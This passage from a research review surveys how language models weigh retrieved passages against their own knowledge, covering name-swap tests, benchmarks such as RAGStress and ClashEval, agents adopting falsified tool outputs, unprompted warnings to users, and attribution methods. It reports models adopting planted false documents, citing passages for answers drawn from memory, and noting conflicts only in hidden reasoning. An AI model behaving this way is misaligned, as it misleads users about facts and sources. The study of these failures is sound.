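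All eight models come from 2023 or earlier. They often answered from memory when names in the passage were swapped, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but mostly gave the false answer when the passage was coherent. The next table gives memorisation ratios for four of the models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame. The columns show how many of the passages supported the model's own answer.

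| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 74.6% |

Xie and colleagues infer a strong confirmation bias from the jump between the first column and the third. Much of that jump is expected, because an impartial reader would go from 0% to 50% once half of the evidence supported the original answer. Relative to that 50%, GPT-4 clearly favours its memory and Llama 2 70B somewhat favours it, while ChatGPT and Vicuna lean slightly the other way. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) also reports preferences both for majority evidence and for evidence that matches memory.

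The order of the passages can outweigh either tendency. Llama 2 7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when the false passage came first, because it favoured the last passage. A test that always used one order could have shown the model relying mostly on false passages or mostly on its memory, depending on the order chosen.

The same models resisted swapped and generated passages to different degrees, which is strong evidence that resistance depends on the text. It doesn't prove that coherence is the reason, because ChatGPT's passages also include claims that support their answers. One describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's official website and mentions a royal palace. Swapped passages have no such supporting claims, so the generated ones are both more coherent and more forcefully argued.

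Incoherence in the edited passages can't explain all of the older results. Longpre and colleagues edited passages in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar answers, yet T5 reverted to memory far more often on the familiar ones. If incoherence had been the main cause, the rates of reverting to memory should have been closer.

### Rewriting the passage to fit the new name

One reply to the objection is to also change whatever depends on the name. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, give the example of a passage about how Roy Raymond and his wife, Gaye Raymond, founded Victoria's Secret. A plain swap changes the founder to Patrick Denham but leaves his wife as Gaye Raymond, whereas a context-matched edit would change her surname too. Hong and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found such mismatches in 27.5% of the swapped passages and in none of those that GPT-4 had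 rewritten.

They then gave models five passages for each of 256 questions from Natural Questions and varied the share of false passages. The table shows exact-match scores as percentages.

| Passages changed | FiD, names swapped | FiD, rewritten | GPT-3.5, names swapped | GPT-3.5, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| 15% | 44.5 | 50.8 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| 25% | 41.8 | 39.1 | 31.3 | 23.8 |
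| 35% | 28.1 | 28.5 | 22.7 | 16.0 |

Rewriting harmed GPT-3.5 more than plain swaps did at every level, but had no consistent effect on FiD. This roughly fits the coherence objection. A model needs some knowledge of the subject to detect that a passage doesn't fit together, and GPT-3.5 could answer 32.0% of the questions without passages, compared with 12.1% for FiD. With 35% of the passages changed, even by plain swaps, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no passages.

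GPT-3.5 was poor at identifying the false passages when asked. When a quarter of the passages had been swapped, 32.3% of the ones it picked out were false. When a quarter had been rewritten, 26.1% of its picks were false and it found about half of the false passages, roughly the same result as marking half of the passages at random.

The rewrites do not isolate the effect of coherence, because only 24.0% of them were swaps with matching context. In the others, GPT-4 revised part of the passage, revised nearly all of it or added sentences that justified the new answer. The scores combine all four kinds. The rewritten passages were also about a sixth longer. To isolate coherence, a researcher would have to compare plain and context-matched swaps of the same names on the same questions, with no added argument.

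Plain swaps are still useful because they make it easy to see exactly what changed, and a model that repeats the substitute has clearly taken it from the passage. Some models will read the awkward passage and reject it, so the adoption rate from plain swaps is best treated as a minimum for how often a model reads the passage. Measuring how readily a model accepts what it reads requires passages without signs of editing.

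### How training shifts the balance

In 2021, researchers worried that models trusted their memory too much. More recent tests, such as Lai and Huang's with false news passages, mostly find that models trust retrieved text too much. These studies used different models, passages and instructions, so they don't show that newer models are inherently more trusting of retrieved text. The comparison by Xie and colleagues suggests that better-written false passages explain a good part of the change.

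Training can also make a model rely more or less on the passage. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) renamed the answer entity in the passage, the question and the answer key. The text stays consistent, so a model that reads the passage should score almost as well as before. BERT, an early language model, lost 2.4 points on SQuAD, whose annotators had marked each answer in its passage. It lost 23 points on TriviaQA, whose questions were paired with passages automatically, without checking that the passages contained enough evidence. Yan and colleagues suggest that such pairs teach a model to associate names with answers instead of reading.

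Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that general instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of requests and good responses, helped with this problem only at first. Reliance on context rose early in training and then declined, even when the context contradicted the model's memory. Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising during the decline, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed it. The pattern appeared with three instruction datasets and with models from the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families.

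Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to training examples in which the context agrees with information the model has already learned. The model can produce the right response from either source, so training on these examples does not favor using the context. The remedies they tried brought only limited gains. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that examples that depend on user-supplied text were rare in all three of the instruction datasets it examined. This scarcity may teach a model to give that text less weight.

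Neither result explains why recent models so often accept false passages. If anything, ordinary instruction tuning should make them less likely to do so. The prompt is probably part of the reason, since the wording of the instruction greatly changed how often models accepted such passages in Lai and Huang's tests.

When a passage's answer is substituted, the model's memorised answer becomes wrong, so the model has to use the passage to answer correctly. When Longpre and colleagues added substituted passages to T5's training data, the memorisation ratio on questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unedited questions rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for those with unfamiliar answers, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% for the training questions. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds counterfactual passages to a newer system's training for the same reason.

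Training a model to rely on supplied text can weaken its other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), tuning the chat model Vicuna 7B on tasks that depend on supplied text made its answers more faithful but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%. The tuned model's shorter answers don't fully explain the drop, because the score also fell among answers of similar length.

In April 2026, *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provided a much larger set of swapped passages for such training, with 99,094 edited samples made from 174,640 questions in SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program draws each substitute from a bank of 76,953 entities, sorted into eight types, and tries up to five times to find one between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original. It discards a sample if the new name was already in the passage or if the old one occurred more than ten times. Most of the excluded questions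 had answers that were not recognisable named entities, so the dataset is of little use for explanations or yes-or-no questions.

Ju and colleagues report that all 200 samples in an audit of the SQuAD part passed every automatic check. The checks confirmed that the new name was present, the old one was gone, the passage had changed and its length was reasonable, which is close to what the program had already ensured. They didn't test whether the passage made sense. In one sample, replacing "Chicago" with "Amritsar" creates a city of "Amritsar, Illinois" and a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. In a TriviaQA sample, which the audit didn't cover, the intended answer is Sri Lanka, but the printed extract from the edited passage still mentions the Maldives. That may be a misprint.

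Such flaws matter for training because a model may learn to recognise damaged passages instead of weighing evidence. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem in a separate program they trained on swapped names to detect conflicts between passages. It scored 98.6% on other swapped names but only 13.6% on conflicts between genuine alternative answers. Hong and colleagues likewise needed both swapped and rewritten passages in the training data to handle both kinds.

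The larger risk is that a model trained successfully on Faithfulness-QA would also repeat an error in a company manual or a planted falsehood, because the dataset always treats the substituted value as the correct answer. This may be acceptable where people maintain the documents carefully. Elsewhere, a model that follows a passage it has reason to doubt should at least tell the user so.

### Telling the user about the conflict

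Most substitution tests don't measure whether a model warns the user about the substituted value. The memorisation ratio is the same whether the model repeats the new value with or without a warning, but the difference matters a lot to the user. Even a correct answer from memory can mislead a user who assumes that it came from the document.

In November 2026, Luo, Rath and colleagues scored these warnings in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on multiple-choice questions, each with a passage supporting a wrong answer. They used only questions that all five models had answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage. Each model had to choose an answer and justify it in two to four sentences. The prompt didn't mention a possible conflict or specify which source to trust, so any warning was unprompted.

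Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. GPT-5.4 did so most often, well ahead of the other four models. The models chose the false answer in most cases on four of the five question sets, including the one from Xie and colleagues, which uses coherent false passages. The exception was the counterfactual part of FaithEval, whose claims are often obviously absurd. The models accepted the most false answers and gave the fewest warnings on psychology questions.

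A language model wrote these passages as whole documents, so the results don't transfer directly to name swaps. The experiment was also fairly small, with at most 150 questions before the researchers removed those that any model got wrong.

Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. This alone doesn't show that prompting for warnings would improve accuracy, because the warning may result from the choice of answer. A model that contradicts the passage has to justify doing so, and the justification will usually mention the conflict. Some models, especially Gemini and Qwen, also mentioned the conflict but still gave the false answer.

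The reasoning that models wrote before answering sometimes contained a warning that the user would not have seen. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, while Claude mentioned it more often in its justifications. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so a researcher who counts the conflicts mentioned in it will overestimate how often users learn of them.

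In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with ordinary requests. One document recommended draining the space around the lungs for a patient with a stab wound, when the correct treatment was to drain fluid from around the heart. The user asked for help adding this recommendation to personal study notes or, in a high-stakes version, to an emergency department's protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models did. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim, which leaves the user with a usable document. The other three models carried out high-stakes requests about as often as low-stakes ones.

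The models were more likely to point out a false claim when it was less plausible. They pointed out almost all claims rated impossible, but only about a quarter of those rated consistent with established knowledge. The relationship is partly circular because the ratings came from the same five models. A model that misses an error will rate the claim as plausible and won't point it out. Ratings from doctors or economists would show whether specialists would also find the missed errors hard to catch.

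## Kinds and degrees of factual corruption

Anyone who maintains a document collection will want to know which errors cause the most wrong answers, and whether a large error does more harm than a small one.

### Four kinds of error in one index

RAGStress, a benchmark published by Yang, Ma and Du in October 2026, compares kinds of error. Its questions come from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. A program turned each of the 14,042 test items into a short reference document. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each document, covering four kinds of error at three severities (subtle, moderate and obvious). The clean and corrupted versions, 182,546 documents in total, share a single index.

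| Kind of error | Change to the document | What severity controls |
|---|---|---|
| Factual corruption | A wrong option replaces the correct answer | How poor the wrong option is |
| Contradiction | An extra statement gives a wrong answer, and the correct one stays | How assertive the statement is |
| Numeric typo | A number in the correct answer loses, gains or swaps digits | How large the error is |
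| Irrelevant filler | Two or three off-topic sentences follow the intact text | How far they stray from the subject |

In 12 of the 15 conditions, a filter limits the search to one kind of error at one severity, and the retriever returns five documents. The other conditions use only clean documents, the whole index without a filter, or no retrieval. Five models answered 700 questions under every condition, which gives 52,500 answers. The prompt doesn't warn them about errors. The impact of error type t at severity s on model M is

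Δ(M, t, s) = Acc(M, clean) − Acc(M, t, s)

This table gives accuracy in per cent. The rows for the four kinds of error average the three severities.

| Context | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
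| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Irrelevant filler | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Whole index | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Factual corruption lowered accuracy by 25 to 71 points. Its severity hardly mattered, as each model's scores at the three severity levels were within three points of one another. All five models did worse with corrupted documents than with no documents, although the difference for Opus 4.6 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

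The impact formula combines two losses:

Δ = [Acc(clean) − Acc(no retrieval)] + [Acc(no retrieval) − Acc(corrupted)]

The loss from factual corruption is the sum of the retrieval benefit that the model no longer gets and the harm compared with answering alone. Llama and Qwen have almost the same total loss (71.4 and 70.1 points), but Llama's is 56.3 points of lost benefit and 15.1 of harm, while Qwen's is 16.9 points of lost benefit and 53.2 of harm. Llama mostly lost answers that it didn't know anyway, whereas Qwen mostly lost answers that it could have given without any documents.

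A model that always copied the false answer would score close to zero, but even Llama scored 27.2%. The correct answers could come from memory, guessing or documents that Haiku failed to corrupt properly. RAGStress measures accuracy, not how often models adopt the false answer, so its results can't distinguish between these sources.

### What the milder errors leave in place

Yang, Ma and Du infer from the small effect of filler that models discard off-topic content more easily than fluent misinformation. In the main text they describe the filler as replacing useful content, but according to the appendix, Haiku added it to a document that still stated the correct answer. The result therefore shows that models can ignore a few stray sentences, but not how they perform when the useful content is gone. Llama's accuracy still fell to 89.1% with the most distant filler.

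The numeric typos are also mild, because the document still names the correct option letter and a model can choose that letter even when the number is wrong. Many exam answers contain no number, and the paper doesn't report how many documents the edit changed. Fasolino found that number swaps often had nothing to change, and counts only the edits that took effect in the dose response. In a price list or a dosing table, the number is the answer, so a typo there could do as much damage as any other false statement.

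Contradictions produced the most surprising pattern. All five models did worst at moderate severity, although Opus 4.6 barely varied:

| Model | Subtle | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.7% | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% | 59.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 35.7% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 23.1% | 33.9% |

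Yang, Ma and Du warn that some of these gaps may be zero. That is too cautious, because with 700 questions per cell, the published rates imply 95% intervals that exclude zero for every model except Opus 4.6. The dip is real for this set of documents, but its cause is unclear. All the models were given the same contradictions. One model wrote them, using a single prompt for each severity, and no human checked the labels. If the "moderate" prompt happened to produce the most convincing statements, all the models would show the dip.

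### Does a model's own knowledge protect it?

In RAGStress, Yang, Ma and Du conclude that a model's accuracy without retrieval does not predict its robustness. Qwen beat Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points without retrieval but trailed it by 45 points under factual corruption.

Results from five models can refute a strict rule, but they can't rule out a general tendency. The scores without retrieval also look odd, because Opus 4.6 scored eight points below Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released nine months earlier. The scoring method may be the reason. The program takes the first letter from A to D in a reply as the answer, so depending on the code, it might misread a reply that begins with an explanation. This method clearly worked with clean documents, but models may phrase their answers differently when they have no document to copy from. If the scoring understated what Opus knows, its contrast with Qwen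 would be much weaker evidence about how knowledge relates to robustness. DeepSeek R1 shows a similar contrast with Qwen, though the same fault could affect its score.

### The exam format

The clean documents make the task unusually easy. Each restates the exam question, names the correct letter and option, and lists all four options with an asterisk beside the right one. Scores of 98.6% and above show that the models can find an answer that is already marked, but they are weak evidence of how well the models would find a fact in ordinary prose.

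The same template also makes factually corrupted documents sound authoritative by attributing the wrong answer to "established knowledge" in the subject, whatever the severity. This may be one reason severity had so little effect. Another may be that an exam question has only three wrong options, which its writer usually chose to be tempting.

Multiple choice could bias the results in either direction. The options include the correct answer, which may help the model recall the fact, but they give a model that is uncertain no way to abstain. Haiku wrote all the corruptions, and its style may suit some models more than others. Two of the five models are also Claude models, although that can't easily explain why the results for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 differ so much. Yang, Ma and Du present RAGStress as a way to compare systems and kinds of error, and don't claim that its rates would hold in a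 real collection.

### Errors of graded size

The earlier *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied the size of the error more directly and let models answer in free text. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. It multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifted years by up to a century. It changed names in three steps, from Bob Green to Rob Greene, then to the fictitious Bilgorn Grevalle and finally to the comical Blob Lawnface.

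The six models date from 2024 or earlier. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude 3 Opus followed the document in 31.3% of cases, GPT-4o in 60.8% and GPT-3.5 in 62.6%. The abstract's statement that models override correct knowledge over 60% of the time is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, all six followed the document in at least 79% of cases.

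Models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the original. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg in the original document. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It answered 45 mg when the document contained that false value, but returned to 20 mg when the false value was 300 mg.

Adoption also fell as the model's confidence rose. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, adoption was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. This is weaker evidence of cause than the result for error size, because the researchers controlled the size of each error but not the model's confidence, and questions that a model answers confidently may differ in other ways.

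Some of the original answers are also wrong. One published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of about 200 metres per second. Multiplying that time by ten gives just over eight minutes, which is more believable, and GPT-4o accepted the altered figure. Such cases make it harder to relate the size of an edit to the plausibility of the result.

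### Two meanings of severity

RAGStress found almost no effect of severity under factual corruption, while ClashEval found a clear effect of size. These findings are compatible because the two scales measure different things. In ClashEval, each higher step changes the original value more and usually makes it harder to believe. In RAGStress, severity is an instruction to the model that writes the corruption, and its meaning depends on the kind of error. An "obvious" contradiction is stated boldly and without qualification, which could make it more persuasive, while an "obvious" factual corruption is a weaker exam option but still one of the available answers.

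Neither scale fully captures plausibility, which depends on what the reader knows. A pharmacist would find a dose ten times too high absurd, but someone who has never heard of the drug would see nothing unusual in it.

### Later tests of plausibility

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how the plausibility of false answers affects whether newer models that search the web adopt them. They chose three kinds of false answers for 418 questions and had GPT-5.6 Luna work them into the search results. The adoption rates are averages over 14 models.

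| False value | Example, for the German chancellor | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Real and easily confused with the answer | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Fictitious or implausible | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| The answer to an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% |

All 14 models showed the same order. Some of the adoptions in the top row are reasonable, because a model that can't name the current chancellor has little basis for rejecting a former one. The models still adopted confusable values 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) also adopted them about half the time on a subset of the questions, and 33% to 40% of the time when they could answer unaided.

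Plausibility still has an effect when the model is told to ignore the document. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions that it answered consistently and told it to rely on its own knowledge. It kept its answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible contrary claim and only 33.7% when the contrary claim was plausible. An implausible claim might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

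However, the passages differed in more than plausibility. The plausible ones were existing texts about questions with more than one acceptable answer, while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones. When GPT-5.2 followed a plausible passage, it broke its instructions but did not necessarily give a false answer.

### Later tests of confidence

The evidence on confidence is more mixed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions from PopQA and used the subject's Wikipedia traffic as a proxy for how well models know the fact. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 repeated the false value at least 94% of the time, even for the best-known subjects. Only Llama 4 Maverick repeated it less often for famous subjects (72.0%) than for obscure ones (94.7%).

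The other models showed a relation between a subject's fame and how often they adopted the false value when the prompt included the model's own earlier answer as a previous turn of the conversation. GPT-5.5 adopted the false value for 94.6% of the obscure subjects and 71.0% of the famous ones. Claude's figures were almost the same as GPT-5.5's, while Gemini's barely changed. The earlier answer may not be the whole cause, because this version of the prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed.

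Plausibility complicates this result as well. Jeripity Venkata drew the false values at random from answers to the same type of question, so some were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model can recognise such an error more easily when it knows the subject, so part of the apparent effect of confidence may come from implausible substitutes. After Jeripity Venkata removed the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence, its relation with fame was weaker but still present.

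Lai and Huang used full passages and free-text answers, and found a clearer benefit of prior knowledge. When the prompt allowed GPT-5.1 to use both the passage and its own knowledge, it adopted 92.0% of the false answers about events after its training and 42.7% of those about earlier events. The difference was much smaller for DeepSeek V3, which adopted 93.4% and 79.9%. Lai and Huang asked the model to give the answer it believed, whereas Jeripity Venkata's first test placed the false sentence before the question without such an instruction. A model that takes the sentence as a premise may repeat it even if it knows the fact well. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5's adoption rate fell to 6.1% and Claude's to 7.6%, but DeepSeek's was still 70.8%.

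### The cost of a large error

Agents adopt large errors less often, but this doesn't make those errors safer, because each one adopted can do more harm. In a separate test, Yang, Song and colleagues altered the output of a program that agents used for arithmetic. The agents adopted 35.5% of the altered results when the error was between 1% and 100%, and 24.5% when it was between 101% and 10,000%. Adoption fell by less than a third while the typical error grew about a hundredfold, so the average error that reached the user was much larger.

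These rates don't carry over to retrieved text. When the researchers put the same outputs in the prompt as context, six of the models adopted only 3.8% of the smaller errors, compared with 40.2% when the outputs came from the tool. The reasoning about harm still applies wherever larger errors do more harm. This is clearly true of drug doses, but for a question with one right answer, such as a person's birthplace, a slightly wrong answer may be as useless as a very wrong one.

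### Stores with both clean and corrupted documents

In RAGStress, searching the whole index lowered scores far less than searching only factually corrupted documents. Qwen scored 29.9% with factually corrupted documents alone and 81.6% with the whole index, even though about 79% of the documents retrieved from the whole index were corrupted. Opus 4.6 lost only 4.7 points compared with clean retrieval.

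The models saw less false text than that 79% suggests. Of the 12 corrupted versions of each document, only three replace the right answer with a wrong one. Another three state both, and the other six still identify the correct option. It is fairer to compare against the average over the four kinds of error, which is 65.9% for Qwen. Measured that way, Qwen gained 16 points from the whole index instead of 52, and the other models gained between 5 and 14. The remaining advantage probably comes from having several versions to compare, since on average about one of the five retrieved documents was clean.

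ClashEval includes a smaller test of the same kind. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false value instead of its own correct answer in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%. For Claude 3 Opus, the rate fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. But with the extra documents, Claude also corrected its own wrong answers less often, giving the main document's correct answer in 77.8% of cases, down from 90.1%.

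*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) directly sets the share of misleading text in the prompt at 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 began to lose accuracy even at a small share and often abandoned correct answers at 67% and above. Chen and colleagues earlier saw a similar shift in an older model as they edited more of the passages it was given.

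The share of corrupted documents in a store does not reliably predict their share in a prompt. RAGStress includes a clean version of every document in its index, with nearly the same wording as the corrupted versions, so the retriever can easily find it. In a company's files, however, an outdated policy may be the only document on its subject, and a question about it would then get a wholly corrupted context even if every other file were correct.

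## Tracing an answer to a passage or to the model's memory

Adoption and accuracy rates describe how a model behaves across hundreds of questions. Someone checking a single answer usually wants to know whether it came from the cited passage. They can ask whether the passage supports the answer, whether the answer would change without the passage, and whether the model took the answer from it.

A model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees with the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation, and counts a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and causally affected it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies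 text that led the model to write it.

| What the model did | Passage supports the answer | Answer changes without the passage | Answer came from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the answer from the only passage that has it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copied it from one of two passages that have it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copied it, but also knows it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answered from memory and cited the passage | Yes | No | No |
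| Misread the passage | No | Yes | Yes |

Neither a support check nor a deletion can always show whether the model copied an answer from a passage or remembered it. But deletion can locate a misread passage that a support check would miss.

The last column also assumes that each answer has only one source, either the passage or the model's memory. A model that reads a fact it already knows may well use both, and no edit to the text can measure how much each contributed.

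### Leave-one-out scores

To compute a leave-one-out score, the researcher keeps the response R that the model gave to question Q with the full context C, removes one source sᵢ (a sentence or a passage), and computes how probable the same response is now:

LOOᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the removal halved the probability of the response. Each score takes only one extra pass through the model, because the model doesn't write anything new. The researcher needs the model's token probabilities with and without the context, which developers of closed models generally don't provide.

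Suppose that passages A and B both state the answer. One invented model needs the text to answer, and another already knows the fact.

| Context | Probability of the response, model that needs the text | Probability of the response, model that knows the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A and B present | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A removed | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B removed | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Both removed | 0.05 | 0.85 |

For both models, A scores log(0.90/0.88) = 0.02 and B scores log(0.90/0.89) = 0.01. These low scores wrongly suggest that neither passage mattered to the model that depends on the text. Removing both passages together gives a score of 2.89 for that model and 0.06 for the model that can answer from memory. This distinguishes the two models, but it doesn't show whether the second one used the passages when they were present.

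Keeping the response fixed can also hide the effect of a deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man's year of birth, 1990, and then his age, 34. If the researcher deletes the sentence with his birth year from the retrieved text and scores only the age, the score may be near zero, because the model can work out the age from the year earlier in its own response. Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text as well. If a sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" in the next sentence may now refer to John.

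Despite these faults, leave-one-out scores contain information that similarity measures lack. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, tested how well different scores separate useful evidence from distractors. They report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of evidence scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Measures based on shared words or similar meaning came close to 1 when the distractors had been retrieved for unrelated questions, but fell to about 0.5 when the distractors were on topic and contained no answer. The same change lowered the AUROC of leave-one-out by only about 0.01.

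The same paper reports that attribution scores shrink as the context grows, with an elasticity of −0.68. If that holds across sizes, doubling the number of passages lowers the score by about 38%. A fixed cut-off for deciding whether the model used a passage would therefore give different results with five passages and with twenty, even if the model relied on the passage in both cases.

### Random deletions and a fitted model

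ContextCite removes many sources at once instead of one at a time. For each trial, the program keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability and computes the probability p of the original response. It then fits a simple model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was dropped, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The left-hand side converts a probability between 0 and 1 to an unbounded scale. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which keeps the number of trials low. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would need 99 passes.

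Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much less likely the response became. With 32 trials, ContextCite did as well as or better than leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity.

Random deletion should also help with redundant passages, because some trials remove both copies. Fitting the equation to all four rows of the invented example, without LASSO's penalty, gives passages A and B weights of about 2.6 and 2.5 for the model that needs the text, and 0.3 and 0.2 for the model that knows the fact. These weights are more useful than two scores near zero, but for the model that needs the text, they wrongly imply that removing A alone would have a large effect.

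The advantage also shrinks as the number of copies grows. If a fact appears in five copies, all five are missing in only one trial in 32 on average, so a run of 32 trials has roughly a one-in-three chance of never testing the model without the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. They recommend setting aside a few trials to check how well the fitted linear model predicts them.

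### Cheaper estimates

Scoring every sentence of a long document can take far more computation than writing the answer. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts for estimating leave-one-out scores. It stores the original run's computation for the text before the deleted sentence and reuses it, since that text hasn't changed. It can score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response.

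Together these made scoring more than 300 times faster than before, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Small models therefore mostly pick out the same sentences. The correlations are weaker evidence that a small model can show when the large one answers from memory. The large model has probably memorized facts that the small one can only get from the retrieved text, so a sentence could affect the small model's answer but not the large one's.

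In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved a bound on the number of model calls needed to estimate every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε:

calls = O(min{n, √(log(1/ε)) / ε})

n is the number of pieces of context. Once n is large, the number of calls depends only on the accuracy required and not on the length of the context. For ε = 0.01 the second term is about 215, multiplied by a constant that the notation leaves out, so the saving comes only with very long contexts. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

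The method gives each piece of context a deletion setting from 0 (fully present) to 1 (the model can't attend to it). It uses derivatives taken at the full context to estimate how changing each setting would affect the response's probability, and it combines the settings at random to cover many pieces in one call. This requires access to the model's internals, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary pass. The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, under which the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion shrink quickly. Those terms may not be small if removing two pieces together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

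The experiment is small, as Liaw and colleagues acknowledge. Llama-3.2-1B had to find the colour of a heat-sensitive coating in 12 short news items, only one of which was relevant. The researchers computed that item's score exactly, so the method had to estimate scores only for the other 11. Scoring all 12 directly might have been faster.

### Changing a value and asking again

Abbas and colleagues used substitution instead of deletion to measure how often a cited answer comes from memory. They gave models 800 questions from ASQA, each with five retrieved passages, and prompted them for citations. A program then found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and reran the question. They classed the claim as coming from the context if the new answer contained the false number,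 and from memory if it repeated the original.

The program skipped values that also appeared in the question. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained a value the program could edit. Between 19% and 24% of the records remained undecided, mostly because the new answer contained neither value.

| Model | Claims from memory (95% interval) | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation | Answers that object to the passage |
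|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (0.6–2.6) | 1 of 6 | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (4.5–9.3) | 12 of 27 | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (6.1–11.2) | 36 of 38 | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) | 35 of 35 | 96% | 0.2% |
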